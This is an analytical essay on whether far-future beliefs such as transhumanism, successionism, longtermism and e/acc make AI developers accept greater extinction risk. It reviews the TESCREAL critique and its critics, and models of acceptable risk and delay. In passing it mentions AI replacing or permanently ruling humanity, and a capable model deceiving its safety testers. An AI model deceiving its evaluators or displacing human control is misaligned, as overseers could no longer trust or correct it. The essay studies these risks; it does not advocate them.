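# Whether beliefs about post-human and far-future worlds lead AI developers to take greater risks

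## The beliefs and the charge against them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and a few other companies are trying to build one or both. Some of their founders, funders and staff have held unusual views about what comes afterwards: that humans will turn themselves into something other than human, that machines will inherit the world, or that the enormous number of beings who might live in the far future together matter more than the people alive today.

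Critics say that such views make developers more willing to risk everyone's safety. The best-known version of this criticism is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, which groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL and argues that they drive the pursuit of AGI. Other observers attribute the companies' conduct to money and rivalry. Still others point out that many of the people who first worried about AI wiping out humanity came from these same movements, which would make the beliefs a source of caution.

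### The beliefs and their origins

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go far beyond present human biology, for example by ending ageing or merging with machines. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the essayist Ozy Brennan mentions indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and mathematical ability to rival John von Neumann's. A posthuman is a being with abilities like these, whether humans made it or became it. The English biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, when he wrote that the human species could transcend itself "in its entirety, as humanity". The organisation Globaia quotes this line in its digest of Gebru and Torres's paper.

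Max More and Tom Morrow turned the idea into a movement in 1988. They called its members Extropians, after "extropy", a word coined as the opposite of entropy, which More used for qualities such as a system's intelligence, order and capacity to improve. The Extropians were libertarians who trusted free markets more than governments to steer the future. Two participants in their discussions in the 1990s were important to what came later: Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who went on to direct the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then reached a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used "Singularity" to mean the point when self-improving AI makes change too fast for us to comprehend. He expected it in 2045, and thought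 that humans would merge with the machines and that their descendants would "wake up" the universe.

Successionism is the acceptance or approval of AI replacing humanity, even if humans die out. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the idea affectionately in *Mind Children* (1988), where intelligent robots are our offspring and we fade away as aged parents do. The book also describes a robot surgeon copying a human mind into a machine bit by bit, so Moravec offered readers a way to join the robots as well as a reason not to mind being left behind. Dan Faggella, a present-day successionist, holds that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside, according to David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026). Shapiro, who used to believe something similar, thinks the physicist Max Tegmark put the idea best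 in *Life 3.0*, which describes machine life as able to redesign its own hardware and software. Tegmark is a less clear example of a successionist, because a person can think machines more adaptable than humans without wanting them to take over, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which in March 2023 called on laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months.

Total utilitarianism long predates AI and is not about technology. On this view, the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it. Henry Sidgwick recognized in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a large population with a lower average wellbeing can therefore be better than a smaller, happier one. For example, ten billion people with a wellbeing of 80 each have a total of 800 billion, while a trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each have a total of a trillion, so the larger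 population is the better outcome. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The view is relevant to AI because wellbeing counts equally whether it belongs to humans or to software. If digital minds can be happy, and if far more of them than humans can exist, then replacing humans with them could raise the total. The usual rival is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, often those who already exist.

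Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord helped to start it at Oxford, and the Centre for Effective Altruism dates from 2011. Its early members mostly fought global poverty, some by "earning to give", which meant taking a lucrative job and donating the pay. Part of the movement then turned to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time, chiefly because so many beings could live in it. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) presents this view to general readers. In 2019, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill had gone further, suggesting that one might ignore the effects of an act over its first hundred or even thousand years. Bostrom's estimate that the accessible universe could support 10^58 digital people makes this tempting. On that figure, cutting the chance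 of extinction by one part in 10^48 is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people now alive.

Bostrom also introduced the term "existential risk", in 2002. It covers human extinction and the permanent loss of most of the future's value, either of which can happen without the other. A permanent worldwide tyranny might be an existential catastrophe even if humanity survived. Bostrom's wording refers to the annihilation of "Earth-originating intelligent life", a description that would include a galaxy of flourishing machines even if no humans survived.

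The youngest of these movements is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name plays on effective altruism. Its adherents want AI developed as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, set out its principles with a co-author in 2022. The two wrote that the universe tends for thermodynamic reasons towards greater intelligence and energy use, that people should stop resisting this, and that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more worldly argument, that AI will raise productivity and cure diseases, so developing it is "a moral obligation". Torres quotes him in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, a June 2023 essay in Truthdig.

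Some of these views conflict. A transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years has a strong personal reason to fear a machine that displaces humans, while a successionist can count that displacement as success. A total utilitarian favours neither humans nor machines as such, but would see no value in a successor that felt nothing, and Verdon's thermodynamic argument does not obviously rule out such a successor. The Extropians distrusted governments, whereas Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce a ban on advanced AI, with military strikes if necessary. Effective altruists need not be longtermists, and longtermists need not be utilitarians, since anyone who thinks we should spare future generations a ruined climate already accepts that people who do not yet exist matter. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste" begins by estimating how many possible lives are lost for each second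 of delay in settling space, but ends by putting safety far above speed, so accelerationists and safety researchers could both quote it.

### Gebru and Torres's thesis

"The TESCREAL Bundle", by Gebru and Torres, was published in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. Gebru heads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Torres was once a longtermist philosopher. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (roughly Kurzweil's position), cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The acronym does not include accelerationism or successionism. Cosmism is the programme, set out in Ben Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), for humans to merge with technology, upload their minds and eventually re-engineer spacetime. Goertzel is the researcher who popularised the phrase "artificial general intelligence". Rationalism here means the community around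 LessWrong, a website that Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Members train themselves to reason with probabilities and notice their own biases, and many of them decided early on that AI was the thing to work on.

Gebru and Torres set out to identify which ideologies are driving the race to build AGI, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Anuja Jaiswal's (2025) summary of their paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. They examined the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and their funding, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

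They begin with descent. Eugenics, on their account, came in two waves. Francis Galton and his successors tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children, and that wave declined in the 1970s. Another rose in the 1990s, once genetic engineering made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation, this time by individual choice and without state compulsion. Gebru and Torres place transhumanism in the later wave and connect the other six movements to it. Huxley is the hinge of the story, because he was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. (Globaia's digest has Huxley developing transhumanism during that presidency. By its own dates he had popularised the word two years earlier, though this hardly makes him less of a eugenicist.)

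The same people appear under several letters, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and also Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, according to Gebru and Torres. They also find that these circles are still preoccupied with ranking minds. Messages on the Extropian mailing list in 1996 ranked races by intelligence. Decades later, the Centre for Effective Altruism tested a metric that scored people partly by IQ. It gave low scores to people who worked on poverty or climate change and the highest scores to people who worked on AI.

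Gebru and Torres then compare the bundle to a religion, in which a well-behaved AGI brings heaven by solving every problem and a badly behaved one brings the apocalypse by killing us all. They observe that the prominent figures who warn of the second outcome still maintain that the potential benefits are worth the danger. This is the closest the paper comes to a claim about risk-taking, which here means going ahead with AI development despite a recognised chance of catastrophe when a slower or safer course was open. Gebru and Torres also point to the bundle's influence. By their count, Musk, Peter Thiel, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and other present or former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into it. They conclude that the ideologies drive the AGI race, even though many who take part in it do not hold them.

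Gebru and Torres worry most about harms other than extinction. They argue that a system for every purpose is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design proper tests for a machine with no defined use, and that building such systems uses up resources and burdens marginalised groups. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the page Gebru's institute devotes to the paper, presents the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" as a means of escaping accountability. Whether far-future beliefs lead developers to accept a chance of catastrophe is a narrower question than the paper's, so only some of its evidence applies. The genealogy is of little help, because the origins of a view don't determine how cautiously a developer acts on it. The overlap of people is more useful, since it shows that developers met these ideas. The funding counts for more still, because it changes which projects exist.

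### Shared premises and shared conclusions

Brennan grants that the acronym describes a real set of shared assumptions. Yudkowsky believes that nobody yet knows how to program an AGI that would not wipe out humanity, and wants an indefinite pause in research. Andreessen believes that people who push for delay are responsible for the deaths of those whom AI could have helped. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special, that the future will get very strange very soon, that AI will do much to decide its course, and that intelligences descended from ours can and should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would notice a similar likeness between Republicans and Democrats, who argue constantly but all believe in elections. Torres's mistake is to treat people who share premises as if they shared conclusions, and anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as if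 they held the rest. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about advanced AI but have no wish to become posthuman.

This is a serious objection to the causal claim. A belief that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share cannot explain why one wants to stop AI development and the other wants to speed it up. Torres's own explanation, in the Truthdig essay, is that the two men disagree about how probable doom is. Brennan similarly says that the dispute over whether AI or climate change deserves more attention is about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". But the shared premises might explain why both men cared about AGI at all. Brennan's objection leaves open the possibility that these premises drew talent and money into the field and so raised the overall danger, even while many of the believers pleaded for caution.

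Brennan also doubts that alarming arguments lead to alarming acts. Moral philosophers debate repugnant thought experiments all the time, and in studies by Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel, ethicists mostly ignored their own conclusions outside the classroom. Brennan concedes that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they do act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". They guard against it by what they call getting off the crazy train, which means refusing to follow an argument once it gets too strange. When asked how they decide where to stop, they get uncomfortable and change the subject. Torres could fairly make more of this than Brennan does, since a safeguard with no principle behind it depends heavily on who is using it.

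In an FAQ that appeared at about the same time as Brennan's essay, Torres denied ever claiming that everyone who identifies with a letter of the acronym is a "TESCREAList"; an effective altruist who cares only about global poverty or animal welfare would not count. Torres's definition has changed, though. The Truthdig essay defines a TESCREAList first as "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle" and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. By October 2026, the definition was a person who accepts the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. The choice of definition matters for someone like Altman, who has questioned the "branding" of longtermism. He is certainly linked to more than one of the movements, but it is much harder to establish whether he endorses most of them, because that depends on what he believes.

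A better reply is that doomers and accelerationists disagree despite sharing much the same vision of the future. Torres calls the visions of e/acc and effective altruism "more or less identical", in a remark quoted by DAIR, and sees danger in both camps. In Torres's view, accelerationists would rush ahead with little or no regulation, while longtermists might do great harm now to protect an astronomically valuable future. Torres's example is Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war to prevent AGI. Brennan answers that governments have weighed nuclear danger against other dangers since 1945. Whoever is right, Yudkowsky would take that risk to stop AI development, so the example counts against longtermism as a guide to action but doesn't show that it leads developers to take greater risks.

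Researchers inside and outside AI safety have made the same complaint as Brennan. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) write that they think the TESCREAL charge conflates distinct ideas, and that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early proponents believed.

Torres's claim about the role of money has become stronger over time. In 2023 they wrote that Microsoft and Google were "of course driven by the profit motive", but that the bundle was a "no less integral" part of the explanation. Émile Torres (2026), who dates their membership of the movement to 2009 to 2019, argues in *The Media Is Failing Us* that the AI companies began for ideological reasons and that profit became a significant factor only after the release of ChatGPT in 2022. This version is easier to test because it separates the founding of the companies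 from what they did once there was a lot of money to make. It also implies that the ideological explanation may be weaker for decisions made since 2022 than for earlier ones.

### Becoming posthuman and being replaced

The term "successionism" spread through the press in 2026. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) starts from the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition in Vox, which says successionists think AI is humanity's rightful heir, possibly our moral superior, and that we should hand the world over to it even if we go extinct. Torres objects that the term describes only one faction. Successionists would build autonomous machines from scratch that displace us, which Torres compares to an invasive species displacing the animals of an island. Most TESCREALists instead want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, people who have merged with machines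 or uploaded their minds, and many of them strongly dislike the idea of giving way to strangers.

Torres nevertheless puts both groups under one heading, "pro-extinctionism", because Torres thinks the difference between them would not last. People who hold what Torres calls the coexistence view want to create or become posthumans without replacing humanity, while those who hold the replacement view want posthumans to take humanity's place. Torres argues that coexistence would break down because ordinary humans would be economically and politically useless in a world run by posthumans. They would also keep consuming resources for which the posthumans had better uses, so the posthumans would have little reason to keep them.

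That forecast about posthumans may be sound, but it leaves open what any living developer wants. Torres says that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The passages Torres quotes from Amodei are tentative. They say there is "a chance" of radically modifying human biology and that uploaded minds "might someday" help people past their physical limits, with risks attached. Torres reads the risks as obstacles to a goal already chosen. Altman fits the category of would-be posthuman better. He has argued that humans will survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and he signed up with Nectome, a company that preserves brains for later uploading. Counting either man as in favour of extinction repeats the step Brennan objected to, which is attributing to people what someone else thinks would follow from their assumptions.

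Some statements are hard to classify. On 5 October 2026 Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has nothing left to do. The AI critic Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people read it this way, and raises the alternative of disempowerment, in which humans survive but are no longer in charge. An employee of a large AI laboratory described that prospect to Ruxandra Teslo (2026), who reports the conversation in *Handing over humanity*. He said that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he could see no other, and it was better than everyone dying. Teslo writes that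 he sounded resigned. Resignation could make a developer careless just as enthusiasm could, even if the developer holds no theory of cosmic evolution.

The two kinds of future give people different reasons to care about risk. Someone who hopes to become posthuman has reason to care about controlling AI, because an uncontrollable AI could kill them before they are transformed. They might also be in a hurry, since the transformation has to come within their lifetime. A successionist has less to lose from human extinction if the machines are worthy successors. Whether believing in such a succession makes people reckless is a separate question from whether it would be good.

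### What the causal claim requires

The charge that a belief contributes to risk-taking consists of four claims, and establishing only one or two of them does not establish the charge.

For the charge to hold, developers must hold the belief, and the belief must recommend extra risk or at least excuse it. Having once attended a conference, taken a longtermist's money or posted a joke about bootloaders is weak evidence of belief, but the looser of Torres's definitions includes many people on no stronger evidence. Similarities among the seven movements don't show whether a belief recommends risk, because Yudkowsky and Andreessen reason from similar premises to opposite policies. A belief can even recommend less risk than ordinary self-interest would.

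The belief also has to enter into a decision. It could do so through a founder's own reasoning, or less visibly through a funder's choice of which project to back or a hiring process that filled a company with like-minded people. If someone professes the belief on podcasts but it plays no part when the company sets a release date, it has not contributed to the release. The decision would also have to have gone differently without the belief, which is the hardest condition to check. If a competitor with no interest in the far future would have trained the same model in the same month for the revenue, the belief made no difference. But the belief need not be the only cause, or even the main one. Profit may have been most of the motivation, with the belief adding just enough to tip a close decision.

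The following sections test these four links. They begin with how much extinction risk a total utilitarian or a person-affecting theorist should accept, because the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone with those views runs an AI company.

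## How much extinction risk each ethical view would accept

Suppose a developer can build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of ending humanity, or wait ten years and reduce the chance to 9%. The numbers are invented, and they don't make waiting look attractive, since ten years is a long delay for one percentage point. Two people can agree on every figure and still choose differently, depending on whose lives they count and how long they think people will live if the project succeeds. We can therefore use the example to check whether far-future beliefs lead to accepting extra risk.

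### The total view and the cost of delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at about 10^13. A very advanced civilisation might get 10^42 computing operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17, so each star could run 10^25 simulated minds. Each century of delay in settling the supercluster therefore loses about 10^38 lives, or about 10^29 lives a second. For readers who would rather not count simulated people, Bostrom gives a smaller figure based on ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

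Taken alone, this is an argument for settling the stars as fast as possible, as Bostrom admits, but he gives more weight to the chance that humanity never settles them. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas anything we do now could hasten or delay settlement only by years or decades. Since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years, Bostrom concludes that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He says a utilitarian's whole duty can be shortened to "Minimize existential risk!"

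The same reasoning favors waiting in the example. Suppose a successful future lasts a billion years and each year is equally valuable. Building now has a 90% chance of securing that future, so its expected value (each outcome's value weighted by its probability) is 90% of the maximum. Waiting raises this to 91% but loses ten years out of a billion, or one part in 100 million. The gain is about a million times the loss.

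A total utilitarian would favor waiting even without counting on galaxies or simulated minds. Waiting would still be slightly better if humanity had only a thousand years left, and the two options would tie at about 910 years. So someone who rejects Bostrom's star counts, but values future people equally and expects our descendants to survive for a few thousand years, should also wait.

Critics usually object that this reasoning demands too much caution. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that it implies reducing existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices, so they think democratic governments cannot use it as a guide. They would rather governments rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, which they think already justifies spending far more to prevent catastrophes than governments do now. A developer who consistently followed the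 total view would therefore give up more for safety than most voters would ask.

However, Bostrom tells utilitarians to minimise risk, and delay is only one way of doing that. Suppose waiting would raise the danger from 10% to 11%, perhaps because a more careless company would build the machine in the meantime. The total utilitarian should then build now, for a reason as overwhelming as the earlier reason to wait. The earlier argument for waiting assumes that one developer's restraint makes everybody wait, which competition may prevent. Since the stakes are so large on either side, a longtermist's choice depends almost entirely on a factual judgement about whether delay reduces the risk, and a founder who is confident of being safer than the competition can easily get that judgement wrong.

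Delaying superintelligence is also different from giving it up for good. A total utilitarian should prefer a 10% risk of extinction to a permanent ban if a future without superintelligence would be worth less than 90% as much as a future with it. But the same person could support a pause of several centuries if it made the eventual launch safer.

### Machine successors and other dangers

So far the arithmetic has treated human extinction as the end of everything valuable. Suppose instead that the AI that killed us went on to build its own civilisation, worth a share *s* of a human-led one. The share would be 0 if the machines felt nothing and did nothing of value, and 1 if their civilisation were as good as ours. Whether it would have any value is a separate dispute. Building now is then worth 0.90 + 0.10*s*. Ignoring the tiny loss from delay, waiting is worth 0.91 + 0.09*s*, which is 0.01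 × (1 − *s*) more.

If the machines' civilisation would be half as good as ours (*s* = 0.5), waiting gains half a percentage point, still about half a million times the loss from delay. Waiting loses its advantage only when *s* exceeds about 0.999999, and hardly anybody could be that sure. A 1% chance that the machines would have no inner life would lower the average to 0.99, unless there is also some chance that they would be better than humans. So a total utilitarian who is hopeful about machine successors, but not certain of them, has almost as much reason to wait as one who thinks them worthless.

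When *s* is exactly 1, building now is better than waiting, but only by the one part in 100 million that the delay would have lost. The belief removes the developer's reason to be careful but gives it no strong reason to hurry, so something as minor as next quarter's revenue could decide whether it builds now.

If the value is above 1, losing control of the AI is a better outcome than keeping it. For example, if the machines' civilisation would be twice as good as ours, building now is worth 1.10 and waiting 1.09. Successionists who think machines would be our moral superiors come closest to this position. But the relevant value is that of whatever AI happens to escape control and kill everyone, which may be nothing like the wise successor they have in mind. Even a convinced successionist could therefore want to wait until developers know how to build a worthy successor.

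A more ordinary assumption can also erase the advantage of waiting. Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, or roughly 1% over ten years, and that a successful superintelligence would remove those dangers. If humanity waits ten years, it has a 99% chance of surviving the wait and then a 91% chance of surviving the launch. The combined chance is 90.1%, against 90% for building at once. On the total view, the two options are then nearly equal, and they tie at a background risk of about 0.11% a year.

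In the model in Binder's (2021) *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, it is best to delay deployment as long as another year of safety work reduces the risk from AI by more than that year adds from everything else. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Spreading safety techniques could therefore sometimes increase existential risk, presumably by making the gamble good enough for these actors to take.

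For a total utilitarian, though, the background danger must be extinction or something equally permanent. A nuclear war that killed billions but left survivors to rebuild would still leave most of a billion-year future intact. The superintelligence must also remove the danger, and developing it must not increase the danger first. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, thinks that systems just short of AGI are more likely to raise death rates than to lower them at first, since they could spread bioweapons quickly while new medicines would still have to go through clinical trials. He takes this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist, but it could equally be a reason not to build them yet.

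### People who are alive today

Bostrom's 2003 paper also argues briefly that a utilitarian who cares only about people who already exist or will exist anyway has reason to favour speed. If none of these people will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each would lose an average of perhaps 40 years to sudden extinction. Bostrom ranks this with poverty and disease, as very important but not overriding. But he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in our lifetimes below 1%, and those who benefited might live for billions of subjective years. On that assumption, living people have an enormous amount to gain if the technology arrives before they die, so this utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first.

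The 2026 paper turns this argument into a series of models. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks a better comparison is a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people already die every day. In his simplest model, people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which corresponds to a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately with a probability *x* of killing everyone then increases life expectancy whenever

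(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true of any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Those limits compare launching now with never launching, a choice nobody is likely to face in that form. Bostrom therefore also calculates how long to wait when safety work steadily reduces the risk. Let *p* be the initial risk and *r* the rate at which it declines, with *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. The wait that gives living people the most expected years is

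*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or no wait at all if the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 20%, and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months. At 50% it is a little over nine years. Very slow safety progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves so little, and very fast progress does so because the job is soon done.

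In the example, building now is better for people alive today. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people die in ten years, which is roughly 7% of those now living once we leave out deaths among children born in the meantime. If the developer waits, 93% survive until the launch and then have a 91% chance of surviving it, so about 85% of people alive today reach the long lives that follow, compared with 90% if the developer builds now. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lifespans, the expected years of life per person are 1,260 for building now and about 1,195 for waiting. Safety work would have to reduce the risk to about 4%, instead of 9%, to justify ten years of delay.

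The case for rushing depends on combining a person-affecting view, which is concerned with living people, with the transhumanist expectation of very long lives. A developer who holds only one of these beliefs has much less reason to rush. If those who survived the launch of superintelligence could expect to live fewer than about 180 more years, people alive today would do better to wait. If superintelligence neither lengthened nor improved their lives, they would have no reason to accept any risk from it.

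Bostrom's model also overstates the urgency because it gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. This produces the right average of 40 years but would kill about 22% of living people in the first decade, three times as many as at his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day. Most people now alive will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die in the early years of a delay than in the model. Using the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about eleven years, which is slightly too long because death rates rise as a fixed group of people ages. The example comes out the same with either rate, since a fall in risk from 10% to 9% over ten years is very slow.

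In a fuller version, Bostrom separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, when researchers can study it and use it in their work. His motto is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If AGI were five years away and carried an initial risk of 20%, the best plan in this model would be to build it at once, if that were possible, and then pause for 1.3 years, launching it 3.7 years ahead of schedule. This plan combines acceleration with a specific kind of caution, and developers may find the acceleration easier to adopt than the pause.

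Bostrom does not present the result as a policy recommendation. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret or military programmes, and leaves the interests of future generations for another paper. In the LessWrong comments on the paper, he adds that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, but thinks it deserves study because it could be one component of a more plausible view.

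Several readers in that discussion thought he had chosen the wrong component. Jan Kulveit objected that a count of healthy years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity on a remote chance of immortality. In reply, another reader pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the simplest way did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. This reader granted that most people care somewhat about humanity's future, but doubted that this concern outweighs their wish to avoid Alzheimer's disease and keep their parents alive.

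However, modest concern for future generations changes the answer. One of Bostrom's readers reran his model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait rose from eight months to eleven years, while life expectancy fell only from 1,120 years to 1,008. The delay was at least four years for every combination of risk and safety progress that Bostrom had tabulated. The argument for a rapid launch is therefore strongest for someone who gives future generations no weight, which is close to the opposite of longtermism.

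### Economic growth and longer lives

Superintelligence might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk a society should accept for faster growth. The answer depends on risk aversion, measured by γ (gamma), which here means how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people are. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing cannot rise above a fixed ceiling at any level of consumption.

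In his first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. Society should stop using it once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, a threshold equal to the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six years of consumption, since it is valued at around $250,000 and consumption is around $40,000 per person. This ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose. With γ at 1, it rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the threshold falls to five, and society should not use the AI at all because the ratio is already about six.

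Jones's second model is closer to the example, because all the danger comes at the moment of adoption. He calculates the largest one-off risk that a society should accept if AI only makes people richer, and the largest it should accept if AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption, same lifespans | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
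|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, neither the example's 10% risk nor a 9% risk is acceptable in exchange for wealth alone, even infinite wealth. If lives also become twice as long, both risks are well below the highest acceptable level. This is because extra money adds less and less to a rich person's wellbeing, whereas a longer life and a lower chance of extinction both give people more years, so one can compensate directly for the other. Jones and Bostrom use quite different methods, but in both analyses the prospect of longer lives is the main reason a large risk can be justified.

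One of Jones's results seems to contradict the longtermist case for caution. If AI leaves lifespans unchanged, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable extinction risk. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, it drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI doubles lifespans, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%. Longer lives with a constant birth rate mean a larger population in every future generation, and this gain matters more when the future has more weight. Jones gives the example of a world where the same number of people are born each year. If their lifespans double, the population eventually doubles, so a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to bring this about.

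Unlike in *Astronomical Waste*, Jones's society must adopt the AI now or do without it forever. If waiting is possible, future generations can have both the longer lives and the lower risk, and a total utilitarian has the same reason as before to be patient. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until the risk can fall no further. Houlden (2024) extended the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to allow growth without AI and pauses for safety work. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that some pausing was optimal for certain parameter values.

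Spending can also reduce the risk. By the values US policymakers commonly use, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's output per person. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases it considers, even if future generations count for nothing. So somebody who cares only about living people may want superintelligence soon but should also want to spend heavily on making it safe, and a developer who neglects that spending is not acting on a person-affecting view.

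### Risking everyone without asking them

In all of these calculations, a gamble with everyone's life is acceptable if its expected result is good enough. Jones admits that in his model a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people would consider the chance of extinction worse.

Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, raises a more basic objection in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025). He describes a taxi driver who reaches a canal just as the bridge begins to lift and offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, including two of the passenger's close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, but notes that the driver,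 unlike Altman, asked the passenger first.

The taxi passengers have much less to gain than Bostrom's heart patient. They aren't dying, and crossing the canal sooner won't let them live for 1,400 years. The heart patient might reasonably accept a risk that a taxi passenger would be mad to take. Häggström's comparison therefore fits a superintelligence that would cure ageing much less closely than it fits the release of a slightly better commercial product, which is the relevant case for most decisions a company makes.

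Häggström argues that an AI that could kill everyone now alive is bad enough without counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He finds much to like in longtermism but calls it "an impractical detour" for this reason. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, though he is wary of relying on such calculations when the probabilities are tiny. He also discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction at which a person would still let AI development continue. Aaronson puts his own at 2%, because advanced AI might save us from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model, because if every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases.

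Nobody can measure these probabilities reliably either. Häggström reports that Dario Amodei has put the danger at between 10% and 25%, a range fifteen times as wide as the one-point difference in the example. A developer could not tell a 10% risk from a 9% one, and might be wrong about whether ten years of research had made any difference. Häggström would instead require companies to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He does not think their safety tests can show this, partly because a sufficiently capable model could deceive the people testing it.

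Häggström argues that companies need democratic consent from the public to build superintelligence, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. He does not ask for informed consent in the medical sense, where each patient may refuse treatment, because if each of eight billion people could veto superintelligence, nobody would build it. The same rule would have stopped most large technologies.

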